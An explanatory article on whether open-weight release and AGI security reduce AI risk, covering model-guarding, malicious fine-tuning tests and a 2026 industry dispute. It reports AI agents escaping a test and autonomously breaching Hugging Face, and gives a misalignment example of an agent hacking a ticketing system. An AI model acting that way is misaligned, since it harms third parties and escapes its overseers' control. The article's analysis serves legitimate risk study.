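# Open release and AGI security as remedies for the risks of advanced AI

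## What do open release and AGI security mean?

People often propose open release and AGI security as remedies for the dangers of advanced AI. Open release means publishing an AI model so that anyone can download, run and change it, and no single company or state controls it. AGI security covers two separate projects: protecting a powerful model from theft and misuse, and making the world's computers hard for such a model to attack.

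AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Definitions differ in how capable the system must be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) requires human-level performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) addresses a system at the level of the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (Peterson, Miller and Duettmann) reserves the term for a system that exceeds people at every intellectual task. These differences matter when comparing proposals, since a defence that holds against a system as capable as a good engineer may not hold against one more capable than any engineer.

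### Weights and what their holder can do

Today's leading models are neural networks, programs made of many connected nodes that learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. A model's weights are the numbers that set how strongly one node affects the next. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly, and the final weights hold most of what the developer paid for. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model costs far less. RAND puts it at under half a cent for a thousand tokens, or about 750 words, where tokens are the word fragments that a language model processes.

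Whoever holds a model's weights does not have to pay to train it. According to RAND, the only other things they need are the model's architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into, and computing power to run the model. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a holder might work it out from them. They can then use the model without restriction or monitoring. Running the very largest models, which fill terabytes of storage, is harder than the low price per word suggests. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a document from the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, point out that serving and retraining such models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so they expect the misuse of frontier open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

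Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished model. It can add a skill, such as fluency in a minority language, or remove a safeguard. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help: refusals trained into the model, filters on requests and answers, and monitoring of accounts. Filters and monitoring usually run on the developer's servers, so someone who obtains the weights does not get them. Trained refusals are part of the weights, and tamper resistance is the amount of effort it takes to remove them. Distillation is the training of one model on another's outputs. It can copy much of a model's ability without access to its weights, even when those weights are well secured.

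The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private and lets other people use the model only through an app or a programming interface. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model through the service, without giving them the weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1.

Companies and journalists often call all such downloadable models "open source", but the term has a stricter meaning. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, has also published a definition for AI. Under this definition, people must be free to use the system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. The developer must also release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially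 equivalent system. The developer may withhold data that it cannot lawfully or practically share, but must describe it, including where it came from and how it was selected. People still disagree over whether this is enough.

Bengio and colleagues explain that Meta's Llama models fall short of that standard because they carry restrictive licences and come without training code. Outsiders who have only the weights can test how a model behaves and examine its internals, but they cannot repeat its training or check all the data it learned from. Tse and colleagues nevertheless count publishing the weights alone as open release, and people debating the risks mostly use the phrase that way.

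### Two senses of AGI security

In one sense, AGI security means guarding the model. RAND's study, for example, examines how a developer could keep attackers, including the best-equipped states, from copying a frontier model's weights. One measure is to have staff work with the model through interfaces that prevent copying, which is feasible because most work with a model does not require free access to the weights. Shah and colleagues also address risks from customers and from the model itself. They would restrict dangerous capabilities to vetted users and treat the AI as an untrusted insider, with narrow access rights and constant monitoring.

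In the other sense, AGI security means hardening the world's computers. Peterson and colleagues expect confinement to fail eventually. Even if the first AGI is perfectly confined, they argue, knowledge of how to build one will spread, and somebody will build another and let it loose. Such a system will often be able to find weaknesses in software and invent ways to exploit them. It will then be limited only by the rules that other computers enforce, and those rules are only as secure as those computers.

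They would rebuild those machines on capability-based security, a design from the 1960s in which a program can use only the resources that someone has explicitly given it. Their best example of software that seems secure is seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls other programs' access to the hardware). It withstood a full-scale trial attack and has a mathematical proof of its security, though the proof assumes, among other things, an accurate description of the hardware.

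The usual contrast between openness and security applies only to guarding the model. Once a model is public, as RAND notes, there is no longer any value in securing particular copies of it. Secure computers are still worth having after publication, and arguably more so. Peterson and colleagues combine hardening with decentralisation. They want many AGIs serving many different owners, with none able to dominate. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, also presents an open and decentralised path as the safest route to AGI, though he ties it to systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning.

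### The dangers the remedies address

Misuse occurs when a person uses a model to cause harm, for instance when a hacker gets its help in attacking critical infrastructure. Misalignment occurs when a model pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that is asked to book cinema tickets and hacks into the ticketing system to take seats that other people already have.

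Accidents are harms that neither a person nor the AI system intended. Shah and colleagues call them mistakes, and give the example of an AI agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line because it lacks the information that the line needs maintenance. In misalignment, by their definition, the system knows that it is acting against the developer's intent, though they admit that they use "knows" very broadly. Real cases may combine different kinds of risk. For example, a misaligned system could recruit a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights.

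Concentration of power is a different kind of danger because it doesn't require a fault in the model. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* describes the extreme case, in which AI lets a small group acquire enough power to severely disempower most people, in an entrenched way that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that spreading access widely is not automatically safe either, since it is unclear whether anyone could then monitor and govern powerful capabilities. It also cautions that concentration alone does not establish that catastrophe will follow. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

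Shah and colleagues use a wider category, structural risks, for harms that arise among many people, organisations or AI systems and that no single party could have prevented by behaving better. They leave these risks out of their technical plan because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions. Even a thorough security programme at a developer can therefore do little about who ends up in charge.

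Supporters of the remedies make roughly the following claims for them, several of which critics dispute:

| Danger | Open release | Guarding the model | Hardening the world's computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Partly: defenders can run and adapt the model too | Yes: attackers cannot reach its dangerous abilities | Yes: attackers find fewer weaknesses |
| Misalignment | Partly: outside researchers can examine the model | Partly: access limits and monitoring contain it | Partly: a hostile AGI can break into less |
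| Accidents | Yes: more people test the model and report flaws | No direct claim | No direct claim |
| Concentration of power | Yes: control passes to many parties | No direct claim | Yes, if there are many AGIs: none can take over the rest |

All three approaches offer ways to detect misalignment or limit its effects, but someone still has to work out how to give the model good aims. This is not an objection to openness in particular. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of the risks of open release because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes this danger worse than closed release does. The lack of evidence is only modest reassurance, and they intend to add the risk if such evidence appears.

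### Release cannot be undone

A developer can release a closed model at any time, but it cannot undo an open release, because anyone who has saved a copy can keep it or post it elsewhere. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take the files down, which according to Bengio and colleagues is a significant barrier to casual wrongdoers. Flaws are also harder to fix in an open model. The company behind a closed model can fix a flaw for all users at once, while the publisher of an open model can only offer an update and hope that people install it.

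Leaking a model is as irreversible as releasing it openly. RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

This asymmetry gives a developer a reason to wait, because a model held back now can still be released later. In a staged release, the developer uses this time to give access to successively wider groups, with checks between the steps. Structured access lets approved people use or study a model without receiving its weights. The caution a model deserves also depends on its marginal risk, which is the risk that its release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. If an equally capable model is already public, another permanent release may add little risk.

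Delaying release is also risky. A few firms or governments might use the delay to entrench themselves, and extreme concentration of power is by definition hard to reverse. The fact that release cannot be undone is therefore a strong reason to delay when nobody has measured what malicious users could do with a model, but a weaker one for someone who mainly fears the people who already control it.

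### What "safe by default" means

A system is safe by default if it is safe as ordinarily built and deployed, without further work on what it aims at. What counts as ordinary depends partly on policy. *senses of alignment by default* distinguishes several versions of the idea, including one that is paired with moderate regulation, such as transparency requirements, safety standards and channels for worried employees. Some analysts instead assume no special policy response when they state their estimates. Two people can therefore have the same expectations about the technology but disagree about what happens by default, because they have different policies in mind.

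The claim that AGI is not safe by default means that ordinary practice is not enough to make it safe, but leaves open how likely a disaster is. A stronger claim is that AGI is catastrophic by default, meaning that disaster will happen unless somebody intervenes. *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues for the stronger claim, with human extinction as the default outcome if governments do not halt development.

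*P(doom|AGI) is high* reaches a similar conclusion by way of computer security. It argues that once an AI is more powerful than people, the slightest flaw in its alignment is enough for disaster, so humanity must patch every exploit and loophole in advance or get very lucky. The author says they are baffled that many people who take the risk seriously put the chance of doom at only 1 to 10 per cent.

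Yet such estimates are coherent. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent does not think AGI is safe by default, since no one would board an aircraft with those odds, but does not think catastrophe is the default either. The disagreement is over whether any flaw in a superhuman system is fatal. If some flaws are harmless, or people catch them in time, AGI can be unsafe by default without being catastrophic by default.

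The two claims also need different evidence. One credible route to serious harm that ordinary practice leaves open is enough to show that AGI is not safe by default, but showing that it is catastrophic by default requires reasons to think that events would take such a route in most cases. The objection that neither open release nor AGI security determines what a model will try to do depends only on the weaker claim, that AGI is not safe by default, so it can succeed even if MIRI is wrong about extinction.

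## Why might open release make advanced AI safer?

Supporters of open release make four main arguments for its safety: more people can look for a model's faults, outsiders can do safety research, no small group holds all the power, and defenders have the same tools as attackers. Early advocates of openness wanted developers to publish source code and designs, but the companies that argue for it today mostly publish weights. This difference matters because nobody can read a neural network's weights line by line, as a programmer can read source code.

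### More people can look for faults

Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin argues in his workshop paper *Open Source AI* that AI designs should be published so that as many intelligent people as possible can examine them. He doubts that anyone can prove an AI safe. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed designing an AI with a mathematical proof that it would stay friendly to people however much it changed. Hibbard cites Shane Legg's argument that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world. He reasons that the same limit applies to proofs about an AI's intentions, because the AI has to carry them out in that world. If there can be no guarantee, wide examination of the design is, in his view, the next best thing. Even if a proof is possible, publication would help, because proofs often contain errors that other people find.

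Hibbard's evidence is his experience with Vis5D, a program for displaying three-dimensional data that he made open source in 1989. His fears about releasing it never came true, and its users were generous with their help. He calls this evidence anecdotal. It is also weak evidence about dangerous technology, because nobody could do much harm with Vis5D.

One objection is that people may not look for flaws, even when they can. A flaw called Heartbleed in OpenSSL, an open-source program that encrypts web traffic, exposed users worldwide. Sarah Myers West, in *Why the security monopoly model doesn't work for AI*, recalls that technology companies then paid for the program's maintenance, but that such funding came only during crises and was never enough. She also points out that machine learning weakens the comparison with ordinary software, because even someone with the code and data can't reliably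 predict what a model will do.

West still considers openness much better than a closed black box, but she has in mind projects that thoroughly document their data and code, which most open-weight developers don't do. Weights alone are enough to test a model, but not always to fix it. A programmer who finds a bug in source code can often see how to fix it, while someone who gets a bad answer from a model may have no idea what caused it.

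### Outsiders can do safety research

Open release lets outside experts work on making an AI system safer, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that it also lets them work on making the system more powerful. If openness speeds up both kinds of work equally, safety research doesn't advance relative to capabilities research. It might even fall behind, because safety researchers already share most of their work and would gain less from further openness than other researchers would.

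Bostrom then gives two reasons why openness might benefit safety more than performance. First, developers get plenty of objective feedback about what their system can do but much less about whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety, and outsiders can correct them. Second, safety is a public good, meaning everyone benefits from it whether or not they paid for it. A developer therefore has a stronger selfish motive to improve performance, while outside researchers and their funders may care more about safety. The argument could reverse for an exceptionally careful and altruistic developer, since openness would let less conscientious people take part.

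Outsiders can help without the whole system being public. Bostrom thinks openness about safety techniques is clearly good as long as it doesn't reveal too much else, and he wants developers to let external researchers contribute where this doesn't expose too much sensitive information. Structured access works this way, but it lets the developer choose the researchers and turn away those whose findings it might not like, whereas a developer can't stop researchers who have downloaded the weights from studying them.

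Ben Goertzel makes a more ambitious claim in *Transparent AGI* (2016), a blog post answering critics of an article he wrote with Hibbard and other colleagues. He admits that any particular AGI might be safer in the hands of a well-chosen group, but he thinks openness also affects what kind of AGI people build. He thinks a diverse community without commercial goals is more likely to build a robust and beneficial system, because even harmless commercial goals lead people to overlook some risks and some promising ideas. Openness makes it easier for a malicious group to get hold of an AGI, but he suspects this matters less than the harm a closed group with good or merely narrow intentions might do with a worse AGI. He says neither side has a decisive argument.

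The weak point in Goertzel's argument is the step from a robust AGI to a beneficial one. His main evidence is the high quality of large open-source projects such as the operating system Linux, which shows that open communities can build complicated software that works. But an operating system has no aims of its own, so its success is little evidence that such a community would give an AGI good aims.

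### No small group holds all the power

Hibbard also makes a political argument in his workshop paper. He says the designers of a superhuman AI act on behalf of all humanity, as elected officials act for voters, and that such agents are always tempted to serve themselves. The usual protection against corruption is transparency, which for AI would have to include an open design. He rejects the comparison with nuclear and biological weapons, where secrecy has arguably been good for humanity. Those weapons can only kill and harm people, so even a selfish elite has reasons not to use them. Such an elite would gain power from using a superhuman AI, however, and could stop anyone else from building one.

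OpenAI's founders gave a related reason when they announced the organisation in 2015. Sam Altman said that humanity restrains its bad members because most people are good, and that many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He feared a single AI far more powerful than anything else, with nothing to counteract it.

The blogger Scott Alexander (2015), in *Should AI Be Open?*, quotes these remarks and objects that the founders discuss who would use a superhuman AI but assume that someone could control it, which he doubts. He also thinks they exaggerate the danger of monopoly, because Microsoft once seemed unbeatable but competitors overtook it, and governments can break up or regulate a company that grows too powerful. A company could escape competition and regulation only if its AI became strong enough to defeat an army before the government noticed. If AI can improve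 that fast, Alexander argues, giving it to everyone is dangerous too.

Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, replied that AI is so complex that companies could easily capture their regulators. His greatest fear is an AI that subtly persuades people in everyday conversation on behalf of whoever pays for it. He compares this with the Volkswagen scandal, where trade secrecy let the company lie about what its emissions software did. Alexander places his hopes in a careful developer he calls Dr. Good, and Hibbard asks how anyone could know that Dr. Good is good. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries about governments as well as companies, and sees open models as protection against officials who would interfere with access to information.

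Bostrom agrees that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of AI, but doubts that many AIs would keep each other in check. Competition among humans did little to protect the other human-like species that once shared the planet with us. AIs copied from one design may all have the same flaw, and openness makes this more likely by letting different developers build on the same code.

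Open release may transfer less power than it seems to. *Open (For Business)* (Widder, Whittaker and West, 2023) found that companies often use the word "open" more as marketing than as a technical description. *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (Widder, Whittaker and West, 2024) argues that claims about openness often distract from how few companies dominate the development and deployment of large-scale AI. In West's later summary of the 2024 paper, the technology giants keep the computing power even when the weights are published, and people learn very little about the training data. She says publishing weights therefore allows "little more than tinkering at the edges", and volunteers who improve an open model are doing unpaid product development for its owner. She grants that this is "not nothing", but she expects more from antitrust enforcement and from investment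 in research outside the AI companies.

Bostrom had described part of this mechanism in 2017. If every developer has the same algorithms, the one with the most computing power will be ahead, and computing power largely depends on existing wealth. He did not think this was necessarily bad, since some people would rather have AI controlled by existing governments, elites and ordinary people, in proportion to their present power, than by whichever laboratory had a lucky breakthrough. But he also wrote that openness could have the opposite effect if hardware is plentiful and only one idea is missing, because a small group could add that idea to everything others have published and win.

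Open release does more to spread control over existing models than over future ones. Open weights reduce a developer's power over its customers, who can keep using a model even if the developer withdraws it or raises its prices. But they don't enable a university or a small country to train the next frontier model.

### Openness can also tighten a race

Alexander pictures AI development as a race between Dr. Good, who will test his AI for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral has the advantage because skipping the testing is quicker. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and give him enough of a lead to make up for this. But if Dr. Good publishes his work, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on while Dr. Good is still testing, so the most careless person in the world effectively decides how fast AI advances.

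Bostrom explains the same problem through the differences between developers in algorithms, data and computing power. Publication removes the difference in algorithms, so more developers end up close behind the leader. Suppose the work needed to control an AI takes six months and can only begin once the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a year's lead can do this work and still be first, but a developer with a two-month lead can't. Having more rivals also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards, and harder for them all to agree to wait.

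The same applies to safety measures that make an AI less effective. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer who is far ahead could put up with this for a while, perhaps long enough to negotiate an international agreement, but a developer in a close race would lose. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* applies this reasoning to real companies. It argues that OpenAI had become a close competitor of DeepMind and, by sharing its results, made it easier for others to become competitors too, some of whom might care less about safety.

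Much of the disagreement is about how fast AI will progress. Alexander worried about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI goes from the level of an animal to far beyond human ability within weeks, too fast for anyone to test it properly. He accepted that openness makes much more sense if progress is slow and AIs are easy to control. Hibbard replied that progress would be slow. The first human-level AI would need so much computing power that only a few institutions could build it, and since it would already be using that power fairly efficiently, there would be little room for a sudden leap. It would also have to learn by interacting with the world, which takes time. A secret project of that size would be hard to hide, so governments could find and stop it.

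Goertzel adds that secrecy makes sense only if AGI depends on one simple trick. If it takes years of work on many components, as he expects, the design will leak anyway, because employees change jobs and companies are bad at keeping secrets for long.

So far, AI development has looked more like what Hibbard and Goertzel expected. Models have improved over years, and the best ones are very expensive to train. That doesn't rule out a sudden leap later. Hibbard's reply also works less well for open weights than for open designs, because it relied on Dr. Amoral needing an enormous, visible project to build his AI. Someone who downloads finished weights can skip most of that project.

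Bostrom also mentions that openness could calm a race, because developers who expect to share in the benefits of AI even if they lose have less reason to cut corners. He suggests that openness adds little risk at an early stage, because early discoveries will have spread anyway by the time they become dangerous. A developer could therefore start out open and close later, but then its early openness would not be a believable promise to share. He tentatively concludes that open science and source code probably increase the risk of an existential catastrophe, mainly because they take away the leader's chance to slow down, while openness about safety techniques and goals reduces it. Viktoriya Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed, and reported that even people who work on AI safety disagreed.

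### The dispute of July 2026

In the summer of 2026, US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July the chip maker NVIDIA published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), against such restrictions. Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face also signed it, and the signatories eventually numbered more than 70 companies, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

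Much of the letter is about the economy, but the signatories also claim openness may be one of the most important paths to AI safety. They argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. With open weights, a broad community can examine how models behave and develop safeguards. Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of the model and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They don't think this justifies a prohibition, and they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard fits badly with their concession, because if nobody can recall a model, it is too late to withhold it by the time it has demonstrably caused harm.

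Three days later, several of the signatories joined NVIDIA in launching the Open Secure AI Alliance. According to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, the members will develop and share open tools for protecting software and AI agents, and find, fix and disclose vulnerabilities. NVIDIA contributed a framework that makes an agent's behaviour easier to test and audit. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) describes this framework as free for general use. Microsoft offered a system in which several AI agents look for exploitable bugs and argue about them, and IBM and Red Hat offered digitally signed patches. SpaceXAI said it plans to publish the weights of its Grok models.

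NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* reports that the Alliance had more than 120 members by August. A working group was drafting guidelines under which organisations would confidentially report AI incidents and near misses, inform the people affected and publish the lessons. The Linux Foundation had asked for comments on the proposal.

Signing the letter was a much smaller commitment than joining the Alliance. Google and OpenAI supported the letter but did not join the Alliance, and Anthropic did neither (Shivam, *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*). Most of what Alliance members contributed is software that surrounds a model, such as scanners and access controls, and much of it would work just as well with a closed model. These tools are useful, but they don't show that publishing a frontier model's weights makes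 anyone safer.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the closed Claude models, answered the letter in a post on the company's website. He agrees that open weights expand access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. He opposes a ban, and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he rejects the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards and that broad access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely in both cases.

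The word "necessarily" is Amodei's. The signatories had claimed that open models strengthen defenders, which could be true even if attackers gain more. But a release that helps both sides makes the world safer only if the defenders' gain matters more, so the signatories' conclusion about safety depends on that stronger claim.

Amodei points out that it is very difficult to apply safeguards to an open model or to monitor how people use it. CBS News reports that, through monitoring, Anthropic discovered people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and it banned and reported their accounts. The publisher of an open model has no accounts to monitor. The signatories could reply that a broad community may invent better safeguards than one company would. That may be true, but a malicious user who runs the model privately doesn't have to adopt them.

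Both sides have money at stake. NVIDIA sells the chips that people use to run open models, and Anthropic competes with those models. Amodei says he has never aimed to protect his company from competition. He would settle the matter by testing all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed.

### Why biology may differ from software

Amodei uses biology as his example of a field in which attackers gain more than defenders from the same model. He fears that if everyone had access to a highly capable model, an attacker could use it to quickly turn a virus into a weapon capable of causing a pandemic, using widely available materials. The attacker only has to succeed once, because the virus then spreads on its own. The defenders have to identify the virus, develop a vaccine, test it on volunteers, manufacture it and get it to billions of people. The model might help them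 design the vaccine in days, but it can't do much to speed up the trials, manufacturing and delivery. Amodei says these steps take years even in the best case, and cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to accelerate vaccines against Covid-19.

Bostrom used a similar example in 2017, an engineered microorganism that is cheap to make and prohibitively expensive to guard against. He added that the danger grows with the number of people who have the technology. If each of *n* independent groups has a probability *p* of releasing the organism, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is one in a thousand, the risk is about 1 per cent with ten groups and about 63 per cent with a thousand. Altman's idea that the good majority will contain the bad minority fails here, because the majority can't undo what one group has done.

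Amodei presents his example as a worry, and it could be wrong. Making a weapon also takes laboratory skills that a model may not be able to teach. Defenders can prepare measures that work against many diseases, such as masks and better ventilation. The tests he proposes could show how much a model helps someone build a weapon, but they would reveal less about how quickly a country could respond.

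Software is more favourable to defenders because they can repair the weakness itself. Once someone has written a patch for a flaw, copying it to millions of computers costs almost nothing, and attacks on that flaw then fail on every computer that has installed the patch. Developers can also use a model to look for flaws in a program before they release it, when attackers haven't seen it yet. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, described cybersecurity to Forlini as a race between finding exploits and patching them (*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, 2026).

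Defenders can lose that race even when a patch exists, because many people are slow to install it. Shivam describes JadePuffer, which the security company Sysdig called the first ransomware operation that an AI agent carried out from start to finish. The agent got in through a known vulnerability. An open model may therefore help a company that updates its systems every day much more than it helps a hospital with old equipment.

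This difference between the two fields makes it hard to say whether open release favours defenders in general. A general-purpose model may be good at both programming and biology, and publishing its weights makes both abilities available.

### How Hugging Face used an open model

The signatories' best evidence that defenders need open models comes from an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes such files. The intruder then stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face could tell that the attacker was an autonomous AI system, but did not know which model it ran on. The attack was later traced to OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test (OpenAI, 2026).

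Hugging Face's AI-based monitoring detected the intrusion. The company then had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the attacker had done. It first tried leading closed models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, through their commercial services, according to Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*. The log was full of real attack commands, and the services blocked the requests because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

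The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, on its own computers. Staff used it to reconstruct the sequence of events, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The work took hours instead of the usual days, and no sensitive data left the company. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises other security teams to plan for the same problem with safeguards.

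Accounts differ on how much the open model helped stop the attack. Yacine Jernite, the company's head of machine learning, said that GLM-5.2 helped contain it very quickly, and NVIDIA says much the same. EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* reports that the security team had already contained the intrusion when it used the model to investigate. In its own disclosure, the company credits GLM-5.2 with analysing the log. This last account is the safer reading, so the episode is a better example of using an open model to investigate an attack than to defend against one in progress.

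People have drawn different lessons from it. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, took it as proof that safeguards harm defence and make American models less competitive. Delangue, whose business depends on open models, told Forlini that open source is the fastest way to get defenders the capabilities that attackers have. The company was more cautious in its disclosure, which advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers but adds that this is not an argument against safeguards on closed models.

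This case shows that safeguards on closed models can hinder legitimate defenders and that defenders can use an open model instead. It doesn't show how often this happens, or whether open models help defenders more than they help attackers. The attacking agents ran on closed models, so the case provides no evidence of how attackers use open ones. Hugging Face also may not have needed open weights. The developer of a closed model could vet security teams in advance and turn off the relevant filters for them, but a team would still have to send its stolen credentials to another company's servers and depend on that company's permission during an attack.

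## How do developers decide whether and how to release weights?

Nobody yet knows whether open models generally help defenders more than attackers, so developers decide one model at a time. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reviewed company practice and the law in several jurisdictions and found no commonly adopted standard for when or how to publish an advanced model's weights.

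The more careful developers follow roughly the same steps. They test what the model can do, retrain a copy to see what a malicious user could make it do, and compare the results with what other models already offer. Then they choose who gets access, and in what order. Nothing forces most developers to do all of this or to disclose how they did it. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta published the weights of its most advanced models in 2025 without any public assessment against its own safety framework.

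### Testing the model and a retrained copy

Developers mainly check whether a model can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes three methods. In an automated assessment, the model works through a set of tasks and a program scores it. In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and try to get dangerous help from the model. In a human uplift trial, some people attempt a task with the model and others without it, and the difference between the two groups' results shows how much the model helps.

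Many large companies have published policies that say what they will do if a model crosses a threshold on such tests. They promise to add certain safeguards or restrict access, and above a high threshold they may not release the model to the public at all. Anthropic held back its Mythos model in this way because of its cyber skills. The companies write these policies themselves, though, and Bengio and colleagues consider the policies' effect in practice largely untested.

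A low score is also weak evidence of safety. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The testers may have picked the wrong tasks, or a more skilled user may find capabilities they missed. In the same month, Anthropic acknowledged that even after extensive tests it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help a moderately resourced state build weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic can still withdraw that model, but a developer that releases weights has to decide on the same sort of evidence and cannot recall them afterward.

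Open models also need a test that is less necessary for closed ones, because users can modify an open model's weights. Tse and colleagues argue that a developer can assess a closed model as deployed, with its filters and monitoring, but should assess an open model by the most dangerous version that a well-resourced user could make from the weights. To do this, the developer fine-tunes a copy on harmful tasks or edits the weights directly, then runs the dangerous-capability tests on the result. Trained refusals matter little in this test because a few steps of fine-tuning can often remove them.

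Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025, it tested how dangerous they could become if someone fine-tuned them to cause harm. Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues at the company describe the experiment in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* and call the method malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train gpt-oss on tasks related to creating biological threats while letting it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, which require breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system. They then compared the altered models with other open and closed ones.

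Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. On one test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology, Zhang reports, gpt-oss-120b (the larger of the pair) scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model. Two open models from Chinese developers, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, did about as well, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add slightly to what open models could do in biology but would not substantially advance it, and OpenAI published the models.

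The 1.2-point gap is reassuring only because of the other open models. Without them, it would have meant that anyone could now do in private nearly everything in this area that OpenAI's customers could do under supervision. The study also can't establish a true worst case, because it shows only what OpenAI's researchers got out of the model with 2025 methods, and anyone who kept the weights can try again with better methods.

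### Comparing the model with what people already have

OpenAI's decision about releasing gpt-oss depended on marginal risk, meaning how much risk the model added beyond that of existing open models. Tse and colleagues propose that developers base their precautions on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that surpasses them would need the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring. One that equals them would need standard tests, and one well below them would need only light measures.

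Government institutes help compare open-weight models with closed ones. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 more capable at cyber tasks than any other open-weight model at the time. It was four to seven months behind the best closed models, depending on the test, while earlier open models had been six to ten months behind. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, found that GLM-5.2's cyber skills resembled those of a closed model from February 2026. But Z.ai released the weights on 16 June and CAISI didn't finish its assessment until 8 July, so the findings could inform users but not affect the release.

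The result of such a comparison depends heavily on the baseline. A criminal who uses a closed model has to get past its safeguards and avoid the people monitoring it, so the relevant baseline is the best model they can already run unmonitored, which is usually an open one. A developer that compares its model only with the best closed models may wrongly conclude that releasing it would give criminals nothing new.

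Marginal risk is hard to measure even after an attack. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, describes break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to the public reports it cites, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China that ran on a DeepSeek model. This is evidence that attackers use such models, but measuring how much the model added would require knowing what the attacker could have done with a different model, or with none.

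### Choosing who gets access

The best-known early staged release was GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text, so it first published only a version less than a tenth of the full size. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the complete model in November, when OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Withholding a model delays access only until someone else can build a similar one, and two graduate students had already built their own copy of the full GPT-2 before OpenAI released it, using about $50,000 worth of computing.

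With GPT-2, OpenAI gave everybody a succession of larger models. Developers today more often finish one model and widen the circle of people who can use it. Tse and colleagues think the relevant question is often which channel to use, rather than whether to release at all. The main options differ in what the developer can still do afterwards:

| Option | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do |
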